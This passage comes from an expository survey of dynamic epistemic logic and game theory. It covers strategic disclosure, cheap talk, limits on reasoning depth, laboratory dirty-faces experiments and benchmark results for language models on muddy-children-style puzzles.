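This argument fails for a goal of secrecy, which requires somebody to keep considering a world possible, because the fuller statement may delete that world. At s, Bill is unsure whether Ann has an offer only because he cannot exclude u. Disclosing her offer deletes u, and nothing she says later can bring it back. If an agent wants only to keep others ignorant, silence is weakly dominant because it preserves the most worlds. Most interesting cases lie in between. In the card puzzle, for example, Anne has to delete enough worlds to inform Bill but not so many that she informs Cath.

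Positive goals are less helpful if the players choose questions instead of statements. In *Question–Answer Games*, Ågotnes, van Benthem and colleagues study two players who each ask the other one question, which must be answered truthfully with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Their example is two spies who each want the same secret and don't mind if the other knows it too. A player with a positive goal does best by asking a question that makes the other player reveal everything they know. But the right question depends on what the other player knows, so the player asking may be unable to identify it.

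A second theorem in *What will they say?* covers any list of statements, one for each agent, that is an equilibrium in every world of the model. The players could have common knowledge of such an equilibrium, but every statement in it is trivial. Each agent must be able to make their statement truthfully in every world, so the statement deletes no worlds. Ann's statement could not be "I have an offer", for example, because she has no offer at u.

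This argument uses only the truthfulness requirement, so it applies to any other notion of equilibrium too. The players can still have common knowledge of a rule that leads to different statements in different worlds, such as "always disclose whether you have an offer".

### What a known rule gives away

These games do not represent what players can infer when their rules are common knowledge. If Bill knows that Ann speaks only when she has no offer, he can infer from her silence that she has one. The payoffs in the large table leave out this inference because they depend only on the content of what the players say, and silence has no content. If the players knew each other's rules, Bill would always learn whether Ann has an offer under three of her four rules, the exception being the rule of never speaking.

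The same difficulty arises in a game from *Boolean Observation Games* (van Ditmarsch and Simon, 2022), where players choose only which of their private facts to reveal, and to whom. Two players, Even and Odd, each shake a penny under a cup, look at it in private, and decide whether to tell the other how it landed. Even wins if both players or neither learn how the other's penny landed, and Odd wins if exactly one of them does. There seems to be no stable outcome, since whichever player is losing would want to change that decision.

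Van Ditmarsch and Simon point out that there is still an equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random. For example, each player can reveal their penny only when it shows heads. Each then expects the other to reveal half the time, and cannot improve their own odds by changing rules. This works only if the players draw no conclusions from each other's rules. If each knows that the other reveals only heads, they can infer that an unrevealed penny shows tails. Both players then always know both pennies, and Even always wins.

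Economists who study voluntary disclosure start from the opposite assumption, that listeners interpret silence in the light of the speaker's interests.

### Why silence should unravel

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published the central argument in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In a simple version, a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect the quality to be.

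Suppose no seller discloses. Buyers then pay the average, 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would get more by proving it, so they disclose. Silence now indicates a quality of 1, 2 or 3, and the same reasoning applies again.

| Qualities that stay silent | What buyers pay for silence | Who would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

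In the end, every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose, and buyers know the quality in every case, even without a law requiring disclosure. These sellers disclose to avoid being taken for worse ones, not because they want to inform buyers.

In dynamic epistemic logic terms, the argument derives a protocol from the sellers' interests. Once it is common knowledge that only a seller of quality 1 stays silent, silence has the same effect as announcing that the quality is 1.

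The argument works only if claims are provable and disclosure is free. If proving quality costs 0.6, a seller of quality 2 nets 1.4 by disclosing and 1.5 by staying silent, so the process stops one step early. Buyers must also be sure that the seller could have disclosed. Suppose half of all sellers cannot prove their quality, whatever it is. If those who can prove a quality of 3 or more do so, the average quality of silent sellers is about 2.57. Sellers of quality 1 and 2 then do better by staying silent, because buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers with no proof, while a seller of quality 3 who has proof still prefers to disclose.

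Even when these conditions hold, the unravelling depends on buyers reasoning through every step and on sellers expecting them to. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using laboratory experiments with a simple game in which senders had private information and receivers acted on what they learned. The senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling began but was incomplete.

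The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they expected. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. Receivers also acted in line with their beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. The failure therefore seems to begin with the receivers. In the example above, if buyers pay 2.2 for a product when its seller says nothing, a seller whose product has quality 2 is right to stay silent. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

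### Claims that nobody can prove

Unravelling stops working if the seller can claim a quality of 5 without proof. Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing, commit the speaker to nothing and cannot be checked. Deleting the worlds where such a message is false would be a mistake, because the speaker could send it in those worlds too. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey information if the interests of the speaker and the listener are close enough.

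In their best-known example, the fact to be communicated is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose a minister has to set a budget, and an adviser knows that the best size for it is θ. The minister's loss is the squared distance between the budget and θ. The adviser would prefer a slightly larger budget, so the adviser's loss is the squared distance between the budget and θ + b. Both of them know b, the adviser's bias.

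The adviser cannot communicate θ exactly. If the minister believed every figure, the adviser would always report θ + b, and the minister would know this. But the adviser may still be able to communicate using two vaguer messages, "low" and "high". Suppose the adviser says "low" when θ is below some threshold x and "high" when it is above. The minister responds to each message with the midpoint of the corresponding range.

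```
  after "low"     the minister sets  x/2
  after "high"    the minister sets  (1 + x)/2

  at θ = x the adviser must be indifferent, so the ideal budget x + b
  must lie halfway between the two:

      x + b = (1 + 2x)/4,    which gives    x = 1/2 - 2b
```

With a bias of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3 and the two budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser who knows that θ is 0.2 wants a budget of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser honestly says "low".

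The threshold has to be above 0, so b must be less than 1/4. If the bias is 1/4 or more, the adviser never prefers to say "low", whatever the value of θ, and the minister learns nothing from any message. A smaller bias may allow more messages. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven.

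The adviser could swap the meanings of "low" and "high", or cough once or twice instead, as long as the minister knows the convention. For any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the minister ignores the adviser, who then has no reason to say anything informative. In the logics of lying, the update makes listeners believe false statements, but here the minister discounts what the adviser says by the right amount and ends up with a vague but true belief.

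### Steering a cautious player with selective truths

A speaker can also mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study this in games where two players, A and B, take turns choosing between two moves. A does not reliably know whether B is rational, so A judges each move by its guaranteed payoff, the worst that could follow. B knows this and can truthfully reveal, before play starts, what B will do at particular points in the game.

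In their smallest example, A moves once and then B moves once. If A moves left, B can give A either 0 or 2, and prefers to give 2, which leaves B with 3. If A moves right, B can give A either 1 or 3, and prefers to give 3, which leaves B with 2.

| What B reveals | A's guarantee on the left | A's guarantee on the right | A moves | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 | right | 3 | 2 |
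| B's choice on the left | 2 | 1 | left | 2 | 3 |
| B's choice on both sides | 2 | 3 | right | 3 | 2 |

When B reveals one true fact, B gains 1 and A loses 1, even though A's guaranteed payoff rises from 1 to 2. A loses because B left out the other choice. If B had revealed both, A would have avoided this loss, as the last row shows. A would also have avoided it by knowing that B is rational, because A could then have predicted both choices without being told.

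B's method does not always work. If A's two possible payoffs on the left were swapped, B's disclosure would guarantee A only 0 there, and A would still move right.

The general theorem covers games of depth 2n, in which each player moves n times. Artemov and Prud'homme call a path through such a game possible if, once B has revealed all of B's own moves along it, A is always guaranteed more by staying on the path than by leaving it. B can bring about any possible path with at most n disclosures. With n = 10, the game has more than a million outcomes, and ten disclosures are enough to steer A to any outcome at the end of a possible path.

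The bound holds because a path contains only n of B's moves, so B cannot reveal more than n moves along it, and the definition of a possible path ensures that A will follow. Knowing which paths are possible is more informative. In an example with n = 2, where A's sixteen payoffs run from 0 to 15 from left to right, B can reach only the outcomes worth 10, 11, 14 and 15 to A. Artemov and Prud'homme leave open how B could efficiently find the best of the possible paths in a large game.

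The result also depends on A being cautious about the future but never asking why B has mentioned the left side and kept quiet about the right. A buyer who reasoned like the ones in Grossman's and Milgrom's models would treat that silence as a warning.

### What logic contributes and what it borrows

The threshold of 1/2 − 2b and the price at which a seller prefers to keep quiet cannot be derived from an epistemic model, because they depend on payoffs and probabilities, which epistemic models do not contain. Once an economic argument has established who says what in which circumstances, an action model or a protocol can represent the result. For example, the biased adviser's two messages become two events with the preconditions "θ is below x" and "θ is at least x".

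In *Distributed iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies*, Witzel, Apt and Zvesper (2018) consider only truthful messages, because agents can't conclude anything definite from messages that may be untrue without further assumptions, such as how likely a speaker is to send each message.

Logic can be used to track who knows what when the players have not all heard the same things. Witzel and colleagues give an example with three players, adapted here to travel plans. Ann prefers the train to the bus whatever the others do. Bill wants to travel the way Ann does, and Cath the way Bill does. At first, each player knows only their own preferences, and these are all they can tell each other.

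If all three meet and state their preferences, Cath can conclude that Ann will take the train, that Bill will therefore take it too, and that she should do the same. Suppose instead that each pair talks separately. Cath hears from Ann that she prefers the train and from Bill that he wants to travel with Ann. Every player knows all the preferences that matter to their own decision, but Cath does not know that Bill has heard Ann's preference. She cannot rule out that he will take the bus, so she cannot decide. A description of the game that lists only the players and their payoffs is the same in both cases.

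Logic also gives a precise account of the reasoning that game theorists attribute to rational players. As Witzel and colleagues note, van Benthem showed in 2007 that the repeated elimination of bad options can be described as a series of public announcements. Each possible world is a combination of choices, so if the three travellers' preferences are common knowledge, there are eight worlds. Each announcement says that nobody is choosing an option that is worse for them whatever the others do. As with the muddy children, repeating the same statement removes new worlds each time. The first announcement removes the four worlds where Ann takes the bus. In the remaining worlds, the bus is the worse option for Bill, so the second announcement removes two more. The third leaves only the world where all three take the train.

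If there are several equilibria, neither theory predicts which one the players will reach. Ann and Bill may both disclose their job offers or both conceal them, and the minister may listen to the adviser or ignore everything the adviser says. What each player should do depends on what they expect the other to do, and common knowledge of the goals and the possible statements does not determine what they expect.

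## Comparing the model's predictions with actual reasoners

Every prediction so far, from the muddy children to the travellers who all take the train, assumes logical omniscience. The agents immediately see every consequence of what they know, because an update takes no thinking time. Their omniscience is also common knowledge among them, because the rule that puts K_a in front of any proved formula can be applied again to the result to put K_b in front, and so on.

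*Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory* (Bayer and Renou, 2016) reports one of several experiments on how far people actually get in working out the consequences of what they know. It opens with Alan Turing's 1950 remark that assuming all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with it is often useful, but that people too easily forget the assumption is false.

### How one poor reasoner stops the others

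In the muddy children puzzle, each child relies on the others' reasoning as well as her own. In van Ditmarsch's example, the only muddy child failed to step forward, which misled the other two because they did not expect her to fail. If they had expected it, they would have made no mistake, but they might never have learned anything.

Suppose all three children are muddy, and it is common knowledge that b never draws conclusions. Even if she saw two clean faces, she would not realise that her own face must be muddy. The others therefore learn nothing from her standing still, and after each request the children learn only whether a or c knows.

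| Request | Worlds where a or c would step forward | Worlds left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| first | 100, 001 | 010, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| second | 101 | 010, 110, 011, 111 |
| third and later | none | the same four |

At 111, a can never exclude 011 and c can never exclude 110, so nobody ever steps forward. Yet b made no mistake by standing still at the first request, since she sees two muddy faces and could not have known whether she was muddy herself. The obstacle is that she would have failed to step forward at 010, which all three children can see is not the actual world.

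If b's limitation is milder, so that b can take this first step but no further ones, a and c still step forward at the third request, and only b does not.

### Information without computation, and limits on depth

The main defence of omniscience is that K_a φ means that a's information supports φ, whether or not a has worked φ out. This fits the truth clause, which refers only to the worlds that the information leaves open. This reading is also the right one for some purposes, such as showing that a secret is safe. If an eavesdropper who draws every possible conclusion cannot learn who holds a card, one who reasons less well cannot deduce it either.

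The defence works less well for the muddy children. When they all stand still, this amounts to an announcement of N only if every child who could know her own state does know it. The update itself therefore depends on what the children have worked out, from the first request onwards.

*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how many levels of nested knowledge an agent can reason about. Each agent has a depth, a whole number that can differ between worlds. An agent knows φ only if φ is true in every world the agent considers possible and the agent's depth is at least the maximum number of knowledge operators (K) nested inside one another in φ. An agent of depth 1 can know that Bob knows p, but not that Carol knows that Bob knows p.

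Announcements use up depth. An agent of depth 3 who hears "b does not know p" has depth 2 left, while an agent of depth 0 does not take in the announcement. The update keeps a copy of the old model, in which nobody has spoken, and agents too shallow for the announcement cannot tell this copy from the updated one.

If k children are muddy, a child can infer that she is muddy from the others' ignorance only if she has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that she does. Arthaud and Rinard also prove that a chain of such knowledge is enough. With three muddy children, child a must know that she has depth 2 and that child b knows her own depth is 1, while the third child needs only depth 0.

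This realism makes evaluating a formula in a given model at least as hard as any problem in NP, because the extra copies can make the model grow exponentially. With ordinary public announcements, evaluation takes polynomial time. The law for merging two announcements also fails, since an agent may have enough depth for one of them but not for both. Arthaud and Rinard describe two simpler logics that keep the polynomial time, but each has an odd side effect. In one, after an announcement, agents can forget everything they knew. In the other, shallow agents can learn what deeper agents have learned from an announcement that the shallow ones could not follow.

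The limit applies only to nesting, so an agent of depth 0 still knows every consequence of the plain facts she knows, however remote. This logic therefore cannot represent a child who sees two clean faces and fails to draw the obvious conclusion. Other logics that Arthaud and Rinard mention limit the number of inference steps, the computational complexity of inferences, or how many formulas an agent can believe at once.

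### The dirty faces game

Economists test the puzzle in the laboratory as the dirty faces game. Everyone hears whether there is at least one "dirty" player, and in each round every player either waits or claims to be dirty. The game ends when someone claims to be dirty, or after as many rounds as there are players. A player who sees no dirty faces needs one step of reasoning, a player who sees one dirty face needs two, and so on.

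Players may depart from the theory's predictions because they cannot reason far enough, or because they reason well but doubt that the others do, so rationality is not common knowledge. The game may also differ from the situation in the model, for example because players who know they are dirty have no reason to say so promptly. None of these would refute the logic, which only establishes what follows from its assumptions. The experiments test whether those assumptions hold, and the main difficulty is telling which one has failed.

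Weber (2001), in *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game*, ran the first experiment, with students from Caltech and the University of California, Los Angeles. In pairs with one dirty player, 87% of responses matched the prediction. When both players were dirty, only 53% matched it in the second round, when each player should infer from the other's waiting that their own face is dirty. Weber found some evidence that players learned with practice.

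Bayer and Chan (2007), in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, pointed out a flaw in the game itself. Weber's payoffs were the same in every round, so a player who already knew she was dirty lost nothing by waiting. If she might wait anyway, her partner can infer nothing from her waiting, and even perfect reasoners may never make a claim. Bayer and Chan changed the payoffs so that waiting unnecessarily reduced a player's payoff.

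Chan (2007), in *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game*, describes an experiment with this change. Ninety students in Adelaide, 42 in pairs and 48 in groups of three, each played 14 games with the same partners. A correct claim in the first round won one Australian dollar, a false one lost four, and waiting paid nothing. Gains and losses shrank by 20% with each further round. Since players were dirty with probability 2/3, guessing in the first round lost 67 cents on average.

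With the correction, 86% of responses in pairs matched the prediction when one player was dirty and 56% when both were, close to Weber's figures. Flat payoffs therefore do not seem to explain Weber's results.

Bayer and Renou removed doubts about the other players' reasoning by pairing each of 249 people with three computers. The instructions stressed that the computers always gave the logically correct answer. In this version, players say in each round that they have a red hat, have a white hat, or cannot know. Most of those who played a full series of puzzles started with 35 Australian dollars for 14 puzzles and lost 2.50 for each one they got wrong. Another 129 people played a single puzzle for a chance at one of five 300-dollar prizes.

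| Steps needed | Chan, pairs | Chan, groups of three | Bayer and Renou, with computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 62% | 52% | 75% |
| 3 | – | 55% | 44% |
| 4 | – | – | 40% |

Bayer and Renou conclude that people can manage two to three steps of reasoning on average, more than earlier experiments had suggested. When partners are reliable, the remaining errors are most likely failures of reasoning. The columns are not directly comparable, however, because the scoring differs. Chan's 62% includes clean players who only had to wait for their dirty partner to make a claim, which takes no second step. In Bayer and Renou's version, players had to name their own colour to solve the puzzle.

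In both experiments, the last step added little difficulty. Chan suggests that players who get past two steps may have found a rule of thumb, such as waiting one round for each dirty face they see and then making a claim. This rule gives the right answer at any depth without any thought about what others know. A correct claim is therefore weak evidence that a player has reasoned as the logic describes.

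Bayer and Renou's players also did better when they repeated a series of puzzles, even when nobody had told them which answers were right. An omniscient agent could not improve this way, because it would have nothing left to work out.

Chan blames both limited reasoning and players' doubt about their partners. Groups of three did worse than pairs at two steps, where players depend on one another, but not significantly worse at one step, where they do not. This supports the second explanation. The game may also have been harder to understand because it used the neutral labels X and O instead of mentioning faces.

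With Chan's payoffs, claiming to be dirty is worthwhile on average if a player is more than 80% likely to be dirty, so we can calculate how much doubt would justify continued silence. Suppose Ann sees that Bob is dirty, and thinks there is a 2/3 chance that he chooses at random and a 1/3 chance that he reasons correctly. Bob waits in the first round.

```
  Ann is dirty and Bob waits     2/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 4/9
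  Ann is clean and Bob waits     1/3 × (2/3 × 1/2)       = 1/9

  probability that Ann is dirty  (4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9)     = 0.8
```

Unless she particularly dislikes risk, Ann should therefore stay silent only if she thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that Bob is choosing at random. Among players in pairs, 94% of those who saw a clean face correctly made a claim, so anyone who stayed silent out of distrust was much too suspicious.

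The most recent experiment, in Lin's *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2025), uses a theory of what players expect of each other. At the lowest level, players choose at random. Players at each higher level believe everyone else is at some lower level, and revise their beliefs about the others as the game goes on. Lin compared a version of a game that people play round by round with one in which they choose their whole plan in advance. Standard game theory predicts the same behaviour in both, but people behaved significantly differently, in the way the theory of levels predicted.

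Lin attributes the difference mainly to wrong expectations about other players, because this theory fitted the results better than theories based on imprecise choices or faulty inference. When Lin (2022) reanalysed Bayer and Chan's earlier results, the outcome was inconclusive, with the theories of levels and of imprecise choices fitting about equally well. Wrong expectations cannot be the whole explanation, since people failed even against fully rational robots in other experiments that Lin cites.

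### Language models and unfamiliar puzzles

A language model could also solve the standard puzzle with a rule of thumb. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore test whether models still succeed when that rule no longer applies. They generate 1,400 puzzles from templates, using three well-known stories, including the muddy children, and four new ones. In one new story, gymnasts know who else has reached an Olympic final but not whether they themselves have. The model plays one of ten agents. It receives a description of the previous rounds and must answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" in the first round where its agent can work out the answer.

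In half of the puzzles, each agent sees all the others, and a formula gives the correct answer. If k agents are muddy and the announcement is that at least q are, then in round k − q + 1 the muddy agents know that they are muddy, and a round later the clean agents know that they are clean.

In the other half, each agent sees only a random selection of the others. No such formula exists, so a program finds the answer by deleting worlds. The announcement is always that at least eight of the ten agents are muddy, which leaves 56 worlds. After each round, the program deletes every world in which a different set of agents would know their own state than in the actual world. The questions concern the third round, the first that requires reasoning about what agents conclude from one another.

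The table gives each model's score from 0 to 1. The score combines how often the model's "yes" and "no" answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

| Model | Known story, full view | New story, full view | Known story, partial view | New story, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (thinking version) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
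| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made almost no difference when each agent could see all the others. When agents had only a partial view, every model did much worse. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly match puzzles to a known pattern and have limited ability to reason about knowledge. The cause of the drop is less clear, because the puzzles with a partial view also require a longer calculation. People who rely on the rule of thumb might do just as badly on them.

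Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46% and 52% on the standard muddy children puzzle, where guessing "yes" or "no" would give about 50%. The models were told to answer first and explain afterwards, and only the first line counted. A model that reasons in its reply therefore had to answer before reasoning, so these scores may reflect the format more than the model's ability. Stronger models have also appeared since the test.

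The correct answers here come from the logic, so a low score cannot count against the logic, but it could mean that the question left something out. The sample prompts for the full-view puzzles do not say that the other agents reason perfectly, and without that assumption "I don't know" would be a defensible answer. But the four models in the table nearly always gave the expected answer to those puzzles, so the omission evidently did not hold them back.

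Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould's *MindGames* (2023) began this line of testing. Gabay and colleagues, who took from it the idea of varying who can see whom, report that earlier work of this kind found limited performance even on standard puzzles. Researchers have since used dynamic epistemic logic to improve models as well as to test them. For example, DEL-ToM (2025), which *Mind the Perspective* (2026) cites, uses it to help models reason about beliefs by doing more computation while they answer.

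Many other tests of whether models can work out what people believe use short stories, for example about someone who does not see that an object has been moved. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether mistakes on such tests come from faulty reasoning about beliefs or from losing track of events. It introduces a tool that represents the preconditions and effects of each action in a story in a formal planning language. Models scored substantially higher when the tool interpreted the story and tracked its events for them. Many of their errors therefore seem to arise before any reasoning about beliefs, at the stage where a logician would still be building a formal model of the story.

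Gabay and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for their own puzzles, in which an external memory would track the state. A model that could also write and run code could check all 56 worlds with a short program.
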